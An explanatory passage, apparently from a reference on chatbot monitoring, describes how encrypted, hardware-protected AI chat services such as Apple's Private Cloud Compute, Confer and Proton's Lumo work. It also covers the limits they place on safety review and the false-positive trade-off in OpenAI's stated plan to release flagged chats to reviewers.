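Large models are too big for most phones, so a private chat usually has to run on somebody else's computer. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, WhatsApp's Private Processing and Confer, a chatbot from Signal's founder Moxie Marlinspike, all use protected hardware. The user's device first requests cryptographic proof of which software the server is running. If that software matches a published version, the device encrypts the message so that only that software can open it. The server processes the message inside the protected hardware and encrypts the answer, and the company's staff can't see either. Lumo, a chatbot from the Swiss company Proton, offers weaker protection. Proton encrypts saved chats so that only the user can open them, but its servers handle the text unencrypted while the model is answering.

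Such a provider has almost nothing to give a court or the police, and no archive for an employee to browse. It also can't do most of the monitoring this reference has described. Reviewers can't read a chat in context, nobody can search last month's messages for a new term, and investigators can't connect accounts by what their users wrote.

The model can still refuse a dangerous request, and a classifier can run inside the protected area. The classifier could stop the reply or show a helpline number. Errors are most tolerable with mild responses like these. The provider would have trouble judging how well the classifier works because it couldn't look at the mistakes, so it would have to rely on test conversations and user complaints.

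OpenAI has said that it plans to encrypt messages on users' devices so that nobody else, including OpenAI, can read them. It also expects automated systems to detect safety problems and pass only the most serious, such as threats to someone's life, to a small team of reviewers. OpenAI can do both only if the software can release a chat when its score passes some limit. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the software would release one in every thousand harmless chats. Users would also have to trust the company not to lower the limit.
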